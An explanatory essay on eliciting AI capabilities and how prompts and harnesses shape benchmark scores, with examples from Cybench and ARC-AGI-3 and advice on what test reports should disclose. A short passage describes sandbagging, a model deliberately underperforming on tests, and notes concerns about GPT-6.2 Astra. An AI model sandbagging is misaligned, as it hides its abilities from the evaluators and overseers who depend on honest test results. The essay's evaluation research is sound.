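Elicitation means trying to get the best performance a model is capable of. Davidson, Denain and colleagues made an early attempt to measure its effect in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). They reviewed techniques such as better prompts, tools and ways of choosing among several answers. They compared these techniques by estimating how much computing power the original training would have needed to produce the same improvement. The estimate was more than five times the actual amount for most techniques, and more than 20 times for some. Several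 of the techniques included fine-tuning, typically at less than 1% of the cost of the original training, so these figures don't measure the effect of prompts alone. The figures also come from models that are now old.

In 2024, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published guidelines for testers that distinguish failures due to real limits on ability from failures that modest work could fix. Refusals and badly formatted tool calls may belong to the second group. Anthropic's safety policy of the same year called for testing versions of a model without the safety training that could hide an ability, and for enough effort to match a realistic attacker. In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute published a protocol for running elicitation as a structured experiment.

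Better explanations don't help if the model underperforms on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A model that understands a task but holds back can score zero, just like a model that can't do the task. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, lists sandbagging among the concerns about OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

### When the prompt contains the solution

The opposite error is to credit the model with work that the prompt writer did. If $H$ had no limits, it would include a prompt containing the answer, and $C(H)$ would be close to 100% for any task a model can finish by copying text. A claim about what a model can do with help therefore has to specify the kind of help allowed.

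Suppose a security test asks an agent to recover a secret text hidden in a program. Testers could give it more and more help.

| Help | Example | What success shows |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer wording | "Recover the secret text. It is one line long, and you may run the program." | The model can do the whole task once it understands the request. |
| General knowledge | A page on how programs of this type usually store secrets | It can recognise which facts apply and work out a plan from them. |
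| Named steps | "Find the part that checks the password, work out which password it accepts, and enter it." | It can carry out these steps, but it may not be able to find them. |
| Answer key | "Enter the password maple7." | It can type a password into the program. |

As in the tests on the toast-making robot, failures become more informative as the help increases. For instance, if an agent can't enter a password it already has, one of its tools may be broken.

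The categories overlap in practice. Lumine's instruction to hit the iron ore looks like clearer wording, but it also names the missing first step. A page of general knowledge can come close to an answer key if its author has seen the test and includes only the two facts needed to pass. SkillsBench checked its skill files for this kind of leak.

Testing the same help on tasks its author has never seen can reveal whether it contains the answers. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes such a test by Duke University and the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that runs reasoning benchmarks. With a hand-built harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the builders knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The model could evidently read the screen and send commands, but the harness had supplied a strategy that worked only on the first game. Two games are too few to show how often this happens.

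Another check is to give the same help to a much weaker model. If that model also succeeds, the help probably contains most of the solution. Otherwise, the stronger model's own abilities must account for part of its success.

A model may also write the help itself. GPT-6 Astra's prompt for assembling a gamepad came from its own failed attempts, so the five successes that followed can't be credited to an outside expert. But they show what Astra could do after practice and feedback, and are weaker evidence of how it would do on its first attempt at a new assembly.

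### Guided runs in a security benchmark

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of security puzzles, measured success with help separately from success without it. In an unguided run, the agent received only the puzzle. In a guided run, it also received a series of questions, such as which file contained the weakness, that pointed to intermediate goals without giving the answers.

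Guided runs let the testers give partial credit, which is useful when most agents score zero on the full puzzle. An agent that answers the first three questions and then gets stuck has shown more ability than one that can't answer any. Guidance also helped some models solve puzzles they had failed alone, though it didn't improve every model's overall result. The models tested are long out of date, but the method still works. The gap between an agent's guided and unguided results is an estimate of how much it depends on someone else to find the steps.

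### The same model at 70% and 100%

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) provides a more recent comparison, in which the help contains no information about the task. It introduced a set of unfamiliar puzzle games to test whether agents can explore, infer a goal and plan without instructions. At each step, the agent receives a grid of coloured cells and a list of legal actions, and it has to work out the rules and the goal by playing.

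The score is stricter than a success rate because it compares the number of actions an agent takes on each level with the number a typical person needed when first playing it. A score of 100% means the agent completed every level of every game in no more actions than that person needed. People can solve all the games, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

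ARC Prize runs some models in two harnesses. The standard one is the same for every company's models and lets a model write notes and carry them forward. The other, called a provider adapter, uses memory features the model's developer designed for it. The table combines scores from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, with scores from ARC Prize's *Results*. *Results* doesn't name the harness for Claude Fable 5.2's higher score, but it was presumably the adapter.

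| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Fable scores 11 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra in the standard harness but slightly lower with the adapter. The adapter also makes the three models look almost equal, partly because no score can exceed 100%.

According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the adapter keeps an OpenAI model's private reasoning from one request to the next and uses compaction, which replaces a long history with a summary. The adapter contains no rules, goals or strategies for the games.

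The effect makes sense given what the standard harness removed. OpenAI found that when it ran an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and used about a sixth as many output tokens.

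Extra computation therefore doesn't explain the gain. GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, also used fewer tokens with the adapter, 49% fewer on games it solved in both harnesses.

GPT-6 Astra still went from 35.2% to 96.7% with the adapter when its reasoning effort was set to "none", which fits the explanation less neatly. If the model really wrote no private reasoning at that setting, there was none to keep, and the gain must have come from how the adapter handled the rest of the history. ARC Prize doesn't separate the effects of the two features, so we can't tell how much each contributes.

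### Did the harness or the model earn the score?

The harness can't account for all of GPT-6 Astra's 99.9%, despite The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness, where GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8%, so most of the improvement between the two models appears even there. When OpenAI gave Sol the same kind of memory that Astra had, it reached only 38.3%. That score comes from the public games, which are somewhat harder than the ones in the official test, but the difference in difficulty is probably much too small to explain a gap of 60 points.

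A third harness, Schema, gave Sol more than memory. It has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). All three of Sol's results come from the same public games and the same weights.

| What the harness supplied to GPT-5.6 Sol | Score |
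|---|---|
| Past moves and brief notes | 13.3% |
| Its own earlier reasoning and a summarised history | 38.3% |
| A general method for working out the rules, written as a program | 95.35% |

Schema gives the model more help, because people decided how it should investigate a game. However, the method contains no information about any particular game, so Sol still had to discover the rules. Extra tries also raised the last score. Sol replayed every game on which it had scored below 80%, this time with a higher reasoning setting, and Zeng and colleagues kept the better result. We therefore can't attribute the whole 57-point gain to the method.

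A stronger model may not need anyone to prescribe such a method. In a test where the harness let GPT-6 Astra run code, the model decided for itself what tools to write for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added others for combat and for predicting patrols. ARC Prize treats such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, since the people it tested had no code interpreter.

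### Should tests use the strongest prompt or an ordinary one?

The argument for testing with the strongest prompt is that many people will use a released model. If only one user in 1,000 would think of a prompt that works, about ten in 10,000 will find it, and any of them can publish it. People can also improve harnesses quickly. ARC Prize's list dates GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% to July 9, 2026. By the end of that month, OpenAI and Zeng's team had published much higher scores on the public games. If the games had been a test for a dangerous ability, the first result would have been badly misleading within weeks.

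Supporters of a common, minimal setup reply that scores achieved with strong prompts measure the effort and skill of the people who write the prompts. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize keeps custom harnesses off its official leaderboard because it wants to measure the model's general intelligence rather than the human intelligence behind a task-specific system. On this view, a truly general system shouldn't need outside help with new tasks. The Decoder later reported that ARC Prize defended its standard settings as the fairest way to compare companies after OpenAI published its results for Sol.

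OpenAI objects that the minimal setup, which removes the model's earlier reasoning, is also unusual, because users of ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex get a model that keeps it. Human players also remember why they made their last move. ARC Prize still thinks a future general intelligence should succeed with only the notes it chooses to keep, but it now reports results for both setups.

François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, proposed a rule for which help to allow. As Noqta quotes it, the rule forbids harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" and permits "general-purpose API settings available to all API users". The rule works well for comparing models because it excludes hidden answer keys. It would be too strict for safety testing, since an attacker can build a harness for one specific target.

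How much help testers should give a model depends on what the test has to decide. To compare models, they should give each the same limited help. To predict what customers will experience, they should use the product's normal settings. To rule out a danger, they should give the strongest help that a realistic attacker could provide, and also consider what the attacker could do without the model. If only an expert can write the necessary steps, and that expert could carry them out alone, success with those steps doesn't show that the model would enable a beginner to do the same. The model could still be dangerous if it let the expert attack many more targets.

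### What a test report should disclose

A report should include the full prompt and describe the harness, because small choices in either can change the result. ARC Prize reworded even its minimal prompt around the time it tested Claude Opus 4.8, inviting models to write down context for later moves, as its *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* shows. Scores from before and after such a change are not strictly comparable. If a prompt would help someone do harm, the testers can show it to independent reviewers instead of publishing it.

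Readers also need to know who wrote the prompt and what the writer had seen. Success means something different when the prompt comes from a subject expert, a benchmark author who knows the answers or a model that has read its own failed attempts, even if the prompts are the same length.

The report should state how much time and money went into the help. Physical Intelligence's air fryer robot apparently needed only half an hour of rewording, which suggests that any user might have found the better prompt. That would be less likely if the rewording had taken specialists weeks. Effort also affects comparisons, since a new model may look better partly because its testers worked harder on its prompts. The report should give actual spending, not just a stated limit. ARC Prize's testing policy caps a run at $10,000, but its published runs of GPT-6 Astra cost between about $17,000 and $50,000.

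A result with help should be compared with a result without help, with all other settings the same. The usual comparison for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% without help and 99.9% with it, uses scores from different levels of reasoning effort. At the "max" level the adapter raised the score from 62.7% to 98.6%, and at the "high" level from 54.8% to 99.9%. The gain was therefore 36 points at "max" and 45 at "high", rather than the 37 given by the usual comparison.

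Finally, the report should give the number of trials for each condition and say whether anyone kept only the best ones. ARC Prize uses a single run per setting, though it publishes replays for others to inspect. That is enough to show that the adapter helped GPT-6 Astra, because the gain was at least 35 points at all six levels of reasoning effort. But we can't tell from one run per setting why the model, in the standard harness, scored 35.2% with reasoning effort set to "none" and only 17.5% at "low".
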